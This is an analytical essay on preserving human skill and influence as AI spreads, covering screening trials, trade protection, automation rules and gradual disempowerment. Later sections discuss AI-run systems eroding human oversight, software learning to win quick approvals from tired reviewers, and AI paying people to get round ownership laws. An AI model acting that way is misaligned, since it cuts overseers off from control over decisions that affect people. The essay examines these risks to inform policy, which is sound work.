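Some protected spaces should disappear. Under a Sunday closing law, shoppers lose some convenience and shop workers lose a day's pay, and patients can lose much more when a practice in medicine is shielded. Anyone who wants to protect a practice has to show that it is worth what people give up for it, including people who never agreed to give anything up.

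### Missed cancers

A Swedish trial of breast screening gives the best measure so far of what patients could lose if screening were shielded from AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software chose whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find cancers. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. The other cancers were found before the next screening or within two years.

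A programme that kept to unaided reading would find 67 fewer of every 1,000 cancers at screening than one that used AI. Healthy women would not benefit, because both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of them. The programme would also need more radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI cut the reading workload by 44%, so the workload without AI is about 79% higher than with it.

The figure of 67 does not mean that 67 women would come to harm, as the rates for each group show:

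| Cancers per 100,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 640 | 500 |
| Found later | 155 | 176 |

Radiologists with AI found 140 more cancers at screening, but only 21 fewer were found afterwards, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, so many of the extra ones were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead doctors to treat cancers that would never have caused harm. We can't tell which from this trial, because the researchers did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The rise in detection itself looks reliable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes similar increases with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and in Germany, from 5.7 to 6.7.

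The best reply is that a programme can use AI for nearly every woman and still give radiologists some unaided practice. Suppose it screens 100,000 women and has pairs of radiologists read 5% of the mammograms without AI. At the Swedish rates, they would find 25 cancers among those 5,000 women, compared with 32 if they had used AI. If the software checked the same images afterwards, it could catch most of the other seven. The total reading workload would rise by only about 4%. Nobody knows whether 5% is enough practice to prevent skill decay.

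This reply works less well for colonoscopy, where doctors can't simply look again. If the imaginary hospital does ten colonoscopies on its weekly AI-free morning, it does about 500 a year without AI. At the rates in the trial of 685 patients, its doctors would find adenomas in 202 of those 500 patients without AI and 274 with it. Most of the trial's gain came from growths smaller than 10 millimetres, and the researchers did not measure whether finding them prevented cancer. Still, 72 patients a year would leave with a growth that AI would have helped a doctor find, so that other patients might be safer in a future outage. The hospital should at least tell patients if their appointment is on the AI-free morning.

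The loss from protecting a practice also depends on the alternative. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. An AI-free morning would harm patients like these very little compared with a morning when doctors can consult AI, but perhaps a lot compared with leaving the diagnosis to the software. Written cases are easier than real patients, but GPT-4 is far behind current models. The loss from keeping any human judgement in such tasks is likely to grow as software improves.

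### Protection for the wrong people

People inside a protected space usually know the most about it and lose the most if it ends, so they have both the ability and a reason to exaggerate its value. For example, a medical college that decides how many hours of unaided practice every doctor needs also influences how many doctors hospitals must employ.

Economists have studied this problem most closely in trade. According to the infant-industry argument, a young industry may learn to match its foreign rivals if tariffs keep them out for a while. The argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect, and an industry that grew under a tariff might have grown without one.

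The Napoleonic Wars provided an unusually good test of trade protection. In 1790, Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin several cotton threads at once, and France had about 900. Between 1803 and 1815, France tried to shut British goods out of Europe. Traders evaded the blockade, but goods bound for northern France took long detours through Germany or southern Europe, while routes to southern France changed much less. Northern spinners therefore gained far more protection from British yarn than southern spinners did.

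Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that regions with more protection built more spinning capacity and kept their lead after the wars. For each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Early machines wore out in about ten years, so leftover equipment alone doesn't explain the lasting lead. Spinning firms in these regions also produced more per worker 30 years later. The wider benefit faded sooner. Value added per person in industry was higher in these regions in 1860 but not afterwards.

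Juhász does not conclude that governments should imitate the blockade. Tariffs on cotton goods continued after the wars, so the regional results don't prove that French mills could have survived free trade, though French cotton exports grew substantially. No official had picked cotton spinning as a promising industry, or the north as a promising place for it. Sceptics can therefore object that such studies leave out lobbying and officials' lack of information, according to an article from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

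Both problems are common when governments choose what to protect. *Trade, Foreign Investment, and Industrial Policy for Developing Countries* (Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare, 2010) cites research showing that Japan gave the most protection and subsidy to declining industries. In Indonesia, politically connected firms were more likely to get protection through import licences, while exporters were less likely to.

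The evidence that protection failed in Turkey, a well-known example, is weaker than its reputation suggests. Anne Krueger and Baran Tuncer compared Turkish industries from 1963 to 1976 and concluded in 1982 that the data did not support the infant-industry argument, but they had not run a statistical test. Harrison later ran one on their data and found that productivity had grown faster in the more protected industries. Krueger and Tuncer replied that the difference was too small to make protection worthwhile.

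Protection failed more clearly in Brazil. Brazilian microcomputer makers improved quickly behind trade barriers in the 1980s, but foreign makers were improving quickly too, and the Brazilians never caught up. The loss came to about 20% of what the country spent on microcomputers, and the government gave up the policy in the early 1990s.

Faster growth is therefore not enough to justify protection. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare apply two tests. Under the Mill test, the industry must eventually survive without protection. Under the Bastable test, the later benefits must repay the earlier costs, after discounting for the delay. By one estimate, Japan's semiconductor industry passed the Mill test but failed the Bastable test. Only the Bastable test suits a practice kept as a fallback, such as AI-free mornings, because such a practice is not expected to survive without protection.

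Under the second test, whether protection is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose protection costs a country 10 million a year, and the industry brings in 15 million a year forever once it can do without help. At a discount rate of 5%, ten years of protection cost 77 million in today's money and bring benefits worth 184 million. Thirty years cost 154 million and bring benefits worth 69 million. The policy stops being worthwhile after about 19 years, but people in the industry will always have a reason to ask for an extension.

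One remedy is to set an end date for protection in advance, along with a condition for extending it. In 1890, the US Congress raised the tariff on tinplate, the tin-coated metal used for cans, to more than 70%, but said that it would lapse after about six years unless home production reached a third of imports. American firms easily met the target. The economist Douglas Irwin estimated that the industry would have developed about ten years later without the tariff, but that the tariff still left the country worse off. Congress had made firms prove that they could produce tinplate, but not that this was worth the higher price. Similarly, a hospital can't show that its AI-free mornings work just by counting how many it has held.

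Danish subsidies for wind power turned out better. They helped Danish firms become world leaders, and one study found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, report that recent research, which uses better methods than the older correlational studies, is generally more positive about industrial policy. The risk of capture by insiders is therefore a good reason to attach strict conditions to protection, but not every attempt fails.

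### People who did not choose

A rule against AI is hardest on people who depend on it. Yao, who supports some AI-free practice, accepts that making students do every step unaided can penalize them for disability, language difference, poverty or poor preparation. Yao also warns that institutions might misuse the argument to deny disabled people helpful automation.

Yao proposes deciding which ability a task should develop and protecting only that. If the aim is fluency or memory, an AI-free exercise may be the right choice. If an essay is meant to teach students to judge sources, they could use AI to search and draft, but then have to justify their main sources, compare one of the AI's claims with the original source, and answer an objection they hadn't seen. A student who needs software to read or write could do all of this. But this approach takes more of the teacher's time, and a student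 with a severe stammer might need to answer the objection in writing.

Closed communities raise a harder problem because some of their members are children. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from the Old Order Amish and a related church stopped sending their children after the eighth grade, and a court fined each of them five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents. The majority accepted that high school threatened the Amish way of life, and thought one or two more years of it would add little for children who were already learning farm and household work from their families.

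Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the majority had weighed the parents' interests against the state's without asking what the children wanted. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that going to high school was against her own religious beliefs. Douglas agreed with the result in her case but wanted the courts to hear from the other two. A child whose schooling ended early, he wrote, might never enter "the new and amazing world of diversity". The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had shown they were acting against their children's wishes.

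Douglas's objection is awkward for anyone who follows Mill in wanting a society with many ways of life. A closed community may add to the variety in a country while reducing the variety open to its own children. Defenders can answer that Amish districts let people choose whether to be baptized, and so whether to accept the rules on technology, when they are nearly adults. But an 18-year-old with eight years of schooling has fewer ways to earn a living outside, so the case for protecting such a community is much stronger if its children learn enough to support themselves elsewhere.

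### Two proposals for choosing

Yao suggests that before an institution adopts an AI system, it should ask "what will people stop learning if this system works?" Most reviews cover what happens if the system fails, so they can overlook abilities that people lose because it works. The loss may be harmless, since few people miss calculating with logarithm tables. According to Yao, preserving an ability becomes urgent when the system affects something important, people treat its output as evidence of human judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or have a decision changed.

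The institution would record its answer in a short statement with five entries. A breast-screening clinic might write:

1. What changes, and who is responsible: software decides how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the chief radiologist answers for the results.
2. What people learned from the old practice: how to find a cancer without a prompt.
3. Who needs that ability: patients during an outage, and the radiologists who check the software.
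4. How the clinic will maintain it: radiologists read 5% of mammograms before the software does, and the clinic records what they find.
5. What would trigger a review: unaided detection falls below an agreed level for a year.

If the clinic filled in the fourth and fifth entries, it would struggle to make only a vague promise that human skill will survive. But it couldn't determine from the statement whether the skill is worth the extra work. Yao offers the statement as a record of people's reasons and has not tested whether it improves their decisions.

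Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to provide a rule that gives an answer. Their score for tacit knowledge is one of several checks that a bank would apply to a job in turn, stopping at the first failure:

| Check | What happens if the job fails |
|---|---|
| Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | The person keeps the job |
| Risk of losing tacit knowledge is below 0.70 | The person keeps the job |
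| Risk to the bank's resilience is below 0.70 | The person keeps the job |
| Risk from regulation is below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Risk to trust is below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risks is below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

Under the protocol, the bank automates a job that passes every check. Automation would halve costs in all four worked examples, so it would be justified each time by an ordinary cost calculation, but the bank automates only invoice entry. It keeps the people who decide what to do when computer systems break down, because five other automated systems depend on them and there is no manual backup. It also keeps senior architects, who approve major designs using knowledge that few colleagues share. The people who coach managers get AI assistance rather than being replaced, because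 the managers expect to talk to a person.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues report that these decisions would survive raising the thresholds by at least 14%. That is weak evidence that they would survive errors in the ratings, and nobody has measured how often two raters agree. The senior architects score 0.80 for tacit knowledge. If a second rater put their need for expert judgement one point lower on the five-point scale, rated the documentation one point better, and called the impact of errors "high" instead of "critical", the score would fall to 0.68 and the job would pass the check.

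One input to the resilience score also seems to work backwards. The stated reason for this check is that people can cope with unfamiliar conditions in which AI systems tend to fail together. Yet, other things being equal, a job's risk score is about 0.17 lower if the person doing it detects new kinds of threat. This could move a job from 0.80, where the bank would keep the person, to 0.63, where it might automate.

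Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also plan to project the scores forward. They assume that tacit-knowledge risk rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so the senior job that scores 0.56 today would reach 0.71 after five years. The bank could automate the job now and schedule a new assessment for when the score crosses the threshold, but by then the people with the knowledge may have left.

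Another warning appears when the bank has automated at least 80% of the working time in a whole process, unless the law requires a person at one of the remaining steps. Suppose a loan application has five equally long steps, four automated and one handled by a person. The bank gets the warning if it chose to put that person there, but not if a regulator required it, even though the person may be equally skilled in both cases.

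The protocol's biggest gap is that it never weighs a risk against the size of the benefit. Once automation clears the 15% mark, a 20% saving counts the same as a 90% saving. A hospital using these rules could keep people doing a job with a resilience score of 0.71 even if automating it would prevent many deaths. The bank's lab is now comparing the protocol with past automation decisions but has no results yet.

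### When a fallback pays for itself

For a fallback, people can weigh cost against benefit directly. Suppose a group of hospitals spends 0.5 million a year keeping staff able to work without its software. A long outage would cause losses of 25 million, and the trained staff would avert 60% of that, or 15 million. If *p* is the chance of such an outage in any year, the fallback pays when

p × 0.60 × 25 > 0.5

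This is true when *p* is above 3.3%, or about one outage every 30 years. The break-even point moves a lot when a single assumption changes:

| Assumption | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.3% |
| The fallback costs 1 million a year | 6.7% |
| A backup system already averts half the loss | 6.7% |
| Staff avert only 20% of the loss | 10% |
| The outage causes losses of 5 million | 16.7% |

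The hospitals can add up wages and training hours, but the loss from extra missed diagnoses is harder to estimate. Shorter outages give them some idea of how large it might be. To learn how much of that loss staff would prevent, they have to switch the software off and watch, preferably with little warning, because staff who have a month to prepare will do better than they would in a real outage.

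The chance of an outage is usually the hardest to know. Ten years without one may not mean the risk is low, because even if the yearly chance were 26%, the hospitals would have about a 5% chance of getting through those ten years. To rule out a yearly chance of 3.3% with the same confidence, they would need about 88 years without an outage. Combining the records of 88 similar hospital groups for one year would help only if their outages were independent. If they all use the same supplier, one fault could stop them all, and we may learn little more from a quiet year for 88 groups than from a quiet year for one.

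Whether the hospital group gains from the fallback also depends on who bears the loss. If patients and other services bear 15 million of the 25 million, the fallback saves the group only 6 million in an outage. It then saves the group money on average only if the chance of an outage is above 8.3%. Between 3.3% and 8.3%, the fallback is worth having for society, but the group would save money by dropping it. A public subsidy or a legal requirement makes most sense in this range.

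When the chance is this uncertain, there is a good argument for keeping the fallback another year if staff would need years to relearn the skill. Dropping it by mistake could leave patients without help in an outage, while keeping it unnecessarily wastes only 0.5 million. The argument is poor if a month's training would restore the skill. People can also repeat it every year, and after 30 years the group will have spent 15 million, as much as the fallback would save in one outage.

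Break-even calculations don't suit every protected space. A research funder could use the same method, but would have to guess the value of discoveries not yet made. A town council deciding whether to pay for a choir's rehearsal room has no loss to avert. It can instead ask how much the singing matters to people and what else they would like the money to buy. The singers know most about how much it matters, but they have an obvious interest in the answer.

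## Would protected spaces preserve human influence as AI advances?

Some advocates hope protected spaces will both provide a fallback and keep people in control of their institutions after AI has taken over most of the work. Whether protected spaces could keep people in control depends on where people's influence comes from now.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures give people a good deal of what they want. People get some of this on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that much of it happens because these systems can't run without people.

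A shopper can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and the shopper has money because somebody needs the shopper's work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Cultures need followers, so a belief that ruins its holders tends to fade when their community fails.

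AI reduces each of these needs. A firm that uses software instead of workers pays less in wages, which leaves people with less money to influence what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little when its citizens are poor or angry, and automated police don't refuse orders. Harmful ideas can spread through AI systems even if the people who believe them suffer. Competition speeds up these changes because firms and states that insist on human control fall behind those that don't. People also stop training for work they expect AI to do, which makes them easier to replace.

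Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state replaced lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say in decisions. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

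The best historical evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to be less answerable to everyone else. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so something other than a state's need for its people can help keep it answerable to them. Norway built its democratic institutions before it found oil, which is a reason to strengthen such institutions before AI takes over much of the work.

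### Were institutions ever on people's side?

Some readers will object that institutions never served people very well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, though he agrees with the paper's conclusion. He thinks governments and markets often do a terrible job, and that people get by anyway because modern economies produce so much.

The objection is stronger in the case of slavery. Plantation owners depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive and working, but not to consult them. To have influence, people must be both needed and able to refuse. Mowshowitz doubts that paying taxes matters much for representation, and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop turning up for work. If he is right, a protected space that keeps people busy but gives them nothing they could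 withhold would not preserve their influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a chip shortage could slow that progress. But people lose their bargaining power as soon as AI can do their jobs, and it wouldn't help them much if progress stopped the year after.

### Protection as a stopgap

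Several remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* are forms of protection:

- Laws would require human oversight of critical decisions.
- AI systems could act on their own only in some domains, and would face limits on owning assets or trading in markets.
- Governments would tax revenue from AI and use some of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors.
- Cultural norms would favour human control and discourage the use of AI that answers to nobody.

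The paper predicts that such limits will serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Suppose a rule requires human oversight that costs a company 1 million a year, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The fine has to exceed 10 million to deter the company. If better AI raises the cost of oversight to 20 million, the fine has to exceed 200 million. A rule that works today may therefore fail in a few years if the fine stays the same.

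Subsidies have a different weakness in that they can keep people at work without giving them any power. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many now make more elaborate traditional art and share their knowledge more widely than before, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Suppose software makes every diagnosis in the imaginary hospital except on the AI-free mornings. If the doctors went on strike, the hospital could give those mornings to the software and see more patients. The doctors would have real bargaining power only during a software outage, and the hospital could remove most of that power by adding a second supplier.

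Society could try to use protection to give people more power than this in three ways. It could give someone inside an institution the right to refuse, keep a human institution ready to take over from an automated one, or give people a territory of their own.

### A person with a binding say

California recently gave people a limited say of this kind. Its No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. No other American state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the software's output, and must notify the worker. The reviewer has to use additional information, such as managers' evaluations and personnel files, according to Bot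 Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. The worker must also get the name of someone who can explain the decision.

Newsom signed other workplace and health laws at the same time. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes one that bars lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, and another that lets doctors use their own judgment when an AI tool is involved in a patient's care. The rule for lawyers probably does the most to preserve skill, because lawyers must do the work themselves, not just check it.

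None of this stops employers from needing fewer people. If a company replaces a whole department with software, the new laws require it to disclose that AI caused the layoffs, but it can still go ahead. Workers get a human review if software selects them individually for dismissal, but not if the company automates their jobs.

Europe also relies on human review, through the right to human intervention in its data protection law and the oversight requirements in its AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes having a person approve each decision as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A reviewer with 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If rejecting a recommendation takes 20 minutes of paperwork, a reviewer who rejects five has 77 seconds for each of the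 others.

More time may not be enough, because people tend to adopt the software's answer. In an experiment described in the same book, seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparities. The book recommends reserving individual approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest for exceptions, which would at least give reviewers time to disagree.

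The software may also learn to discourage disagreement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could happen when developers treat approval as a sign of success. Tired reviewers quickly approve confident summaries and simplified plans, so training leads the software to produce more of them, and reviewers then find even less to question. The paper describes this feedback loop as a possibility and does not measure it. An institution could check for it by adding some deliberately bad recommendations to the review queue and counting how many are approved. The ordinary rejection rate would be a poor substitute because it also falls when the software improves.

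Even attentive reviewers might have little influence over the direction of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even with a person present at every stage.

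In California, the reviewer's position depends on legislators and the governor. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the law in October 2025, less than a year before signing this one, so one politician's judgment can decide whether such a law is enacted. A later legislature could also repeal it. California's union federation welcomed the law and would presumably defend it, but unions are powerful partly because their members can strike. If AI takes those members' jobs, the federation will be less able to defend the law.

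### An institution that could take over

A human institution that could replace an automated one would give people a stronger position, because officials could credibly threaten to switch the AI off. Sahoo (2026) comes close to proposing this in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance*, which calls for "decoupled capacity streams", bodies that work on long-term problems and have constitutionally protected budgets. Only a supermajority could change these budgets, and governments couldn't divert the money in a crisis.

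Sahoo's reason is that delegating decisions to AI can lead to more delegation. AI systems that select news to attract attention make every crisis look urgent, so officials respond to the latest one and neglect slower dangers. Human deliberation then seems too slow, and officials leave more decisions to AI. With less practice, they become less able to question its advice and delegate even more. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a similar loop for individuals, who hand over harder tasks as their own abilities weaken, but its model is also theoretical.

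Sahoo's equation for human capacity, *C*, is:

next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α)

*D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate, δ is the loss from delegating, and α is the loss from disuse. The loss from disuse applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If officials delegate half their decisions but keep using their own capacity, that capacity shrinks by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years.

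Suppose officials notice the decline and take back every decision. In Sahoo's equation, their capacity still stays at half its old level forever, because the equation has no term for relearning. The model therefore assumes the irreversible loss it is supposed to demonstrate. Battu's model does allow for relearning, and the Navy restarted its training in celestial navigation.

In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years with the main settings and in 8 to 50 years with others. Sahoo finds it reassuring that every setting leads to the same outcome, but none of them could have let capacity grow. The simulations also suggest that protected budgets would delay the threshold to about 38 years, compared with 25 for ordinary measures such as official channels for contesting AI decisions, but it would be unwise to rely on either number.

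Sahoo's historical evidence is also inconsistent with the size of the American federal budget. It consists of a fall in federal spending on prevention from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, supposedly from 86% of the budget to 52%. If 150 billion were 86% of the budget, the whole budget in 2007 would have been about 174 billion dollars, but it was in the trillions.

The proposal may be sound even though the model isn't. The power a parallel institution gives people depends on how much of the work it could take over. If a tax authority's AI handles 10 million returns a year and a human office could handle 2 million, the office could do a fifth of the work in an emergency, enough for the most urgent cases. If AI then lets the tax system grow to 40 million returns, the same office could do only a twentieth, and the threat to switch off the AI would be much less convincing.

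The government could also switch to another AI supplier, which would usually be cheaper than bringing people back. A human institution therefore offers the most protection when every available AI system has the same fault, or when people no longer trust any of them.

A supermajority rule makes the office's protections harder to repeal. If repeal takes two-thirds of the legislature, just over a third can block it. But a government can weaken the office without repealing anything, by leaving its budget alone and sending it no cases until the staff have forgotten how to handle them. The constitution would have to guarantee the office a share of real work as well as money. It would also have to guarantee the office its own records and computers, since the office couldn't take over from an AI system that controlled them.

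### A place of their own

Some writers on AI would protect a territory rather than particular practices. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the Solar System for people who are alive today. It raises the concern that people can't think impartially about whether digital minds should fill the universe if they expect to lose their lives or homes as a result. They could decide more calmly if they were guaranteed a safe place. The reserved area would be a tiny share of the reachable universe, which may contain about a septillion star systems.

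This argument about deliberation assumes that people still decide what happens outside the sanctuary. A commenter on the post separates two kinds of success: humanity survives, or it survives and also keeps control of the future. An AI that was only somewhat kind might allow survival without control. In that case, the sanctuary would be a pleasant place to live, but its residents would have no influence outside it.

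A writer called kh calls for more isolation in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. In kh's view, anyone who starts "fooming", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves or build better successors, should make sure that every living person can choose to move to a galaxy without artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human thinking). The settlers would wake up on a planet much like Earth was before such AI existed. Nothing outside could affect them, and they probably couldn't see what had happened elsewhere.

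The ban exempts the AI that enforces it. That system must probably stay more capable than the people in the galaxy forever, or they could build something it couldn't stop. kh suggests choosing a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe would keep outsiders away. That barrier would be permanent, but the AI inside could change its mind, and the residents could not overrule it. They would govern themselves in everything else, and nobody would intervene if they became fascist or were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease.

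kh gives the whole thing less than a 1% chance of happening. The proposal is mainly a test for people who would trust an AI to improve itself without limit. If they believe that the process would go well for trillions of years, they should also believe that it could keep one galaxy safe for people who want no part in it.

The most concrete version of protected spaces comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes its passage on land use by 2036. In that passage, robots work in special industrial zones, many people live in new tower complexes, and the remaining 99% of the world consists of historic and nature preserves, where Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025.

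That post raises the questions of who would pay for this and who would decide what to preserve. Houses rot and paths disappear without upkeep. If the market decided, rich neighbourhoods would probably survive, while poorer ones might become warehouses. One commenter replied that zoning rules already make most inhabited places something like preserves, and another doubted that AI would ever need more than 1% of the planet's surface.

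Even if the commenters are right, owning land doesn't guarantee power. People could live on 99% of the land while nearly all production took place on the rest. In *AI 2040*, people keep their influence because governments still control AI. The preserves benefit from that control but do not create it.

Governments have taken back protected land after it became valuable. In 1868, the United States agreed by treaty that the Black Hills belonged to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Sioux could not enforce the treaty, and people in a protected space would be in a similar position if an AI system or its owners wanted their land.

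### Do people have to do the work?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that as AI approaches the limits of what is technically possible, biological humans will be the less efficient choice for almost every job. Demand for human priests and poets doesn't reassure him, since people would still need money to pay them. He thinks keeping human labour important to the economy would require enormous restrictions on competition, and he doubts that this is the right aim in the long run.

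Good values might be able to compete even if human labour cannot. In Carlsmith's example, a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, and the parent's care for them directs the guard's work. AI could work on behalf of human values in the same way, as in Christiano's plan for decoupling competition from deliberation. If that works, people could give up nearly all their jobs without giving up control, and protecting human labour would be an expensive way to preserve that control.

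But a parent can dismiss a guard because the parent pays the wages and courts enforce the contract. It is harder to say whether people could still dismiss an AI workforce once they depended on it for everything. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as assuming that people will own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to keep ownership but let their systems make the decisions, because systems that act independently will do better.

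Carlsmith sees rivals that value only growth as a further problem, even if AI faithfully serves whoever directs it. Two countries in an arms race have a reason to reach an agreement, because both would prefer to spend less on weapons. A rival that values only growth has no such reason, and might use up a galaxy's resources just to reach the next one slightly sooner. A society that spent some of its resources on choirs and AI-free mornings would gradually lose ground to such a rival, just as the furniture workshops that trained apprentices lost ground to their competitors.

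Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need to prevent this kind of competition, but he finds the remedy frightening too. An authority strong enough to stop anyone from building such a rival could become a tyranny, or could end learning and experiment. Even if it kept protected spaces safe from competitors, the authority could threaten them itself.

### Getting everyone to agree

Mowshowitz doubts that governments could agree on the necessary limits. He asks how governments that can't agree to pause the development of more capable AI could control its use everywhere. Limits on use have to bind every firm, government and individual that could get ahead by ignoring them, while a pause has to bind only the organisations that can build the most advanced systems.

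Mowshowitz also expects people to help AI systems evade the rules. If the law says that only humans may own companies, an AI can pay someone to sign the papers. If the law taxes income from AI more heavily, people will present that income as their own. A human supervisor who slows things down may soon lose the job to one who doesn't. He still supports trying some of these measures, including the tax, but he doesn't think they solve the central problem.

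This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Reviewing a dismissal takes perhaps a few hours of a Californian manager's time, so the state can probably keep its law even if no other state copies it. A rule that people must design the products and run the factories would raise costs every day, and by more each year as AI improved. California couldn't keep that rule for long if companies could move to Nevada.
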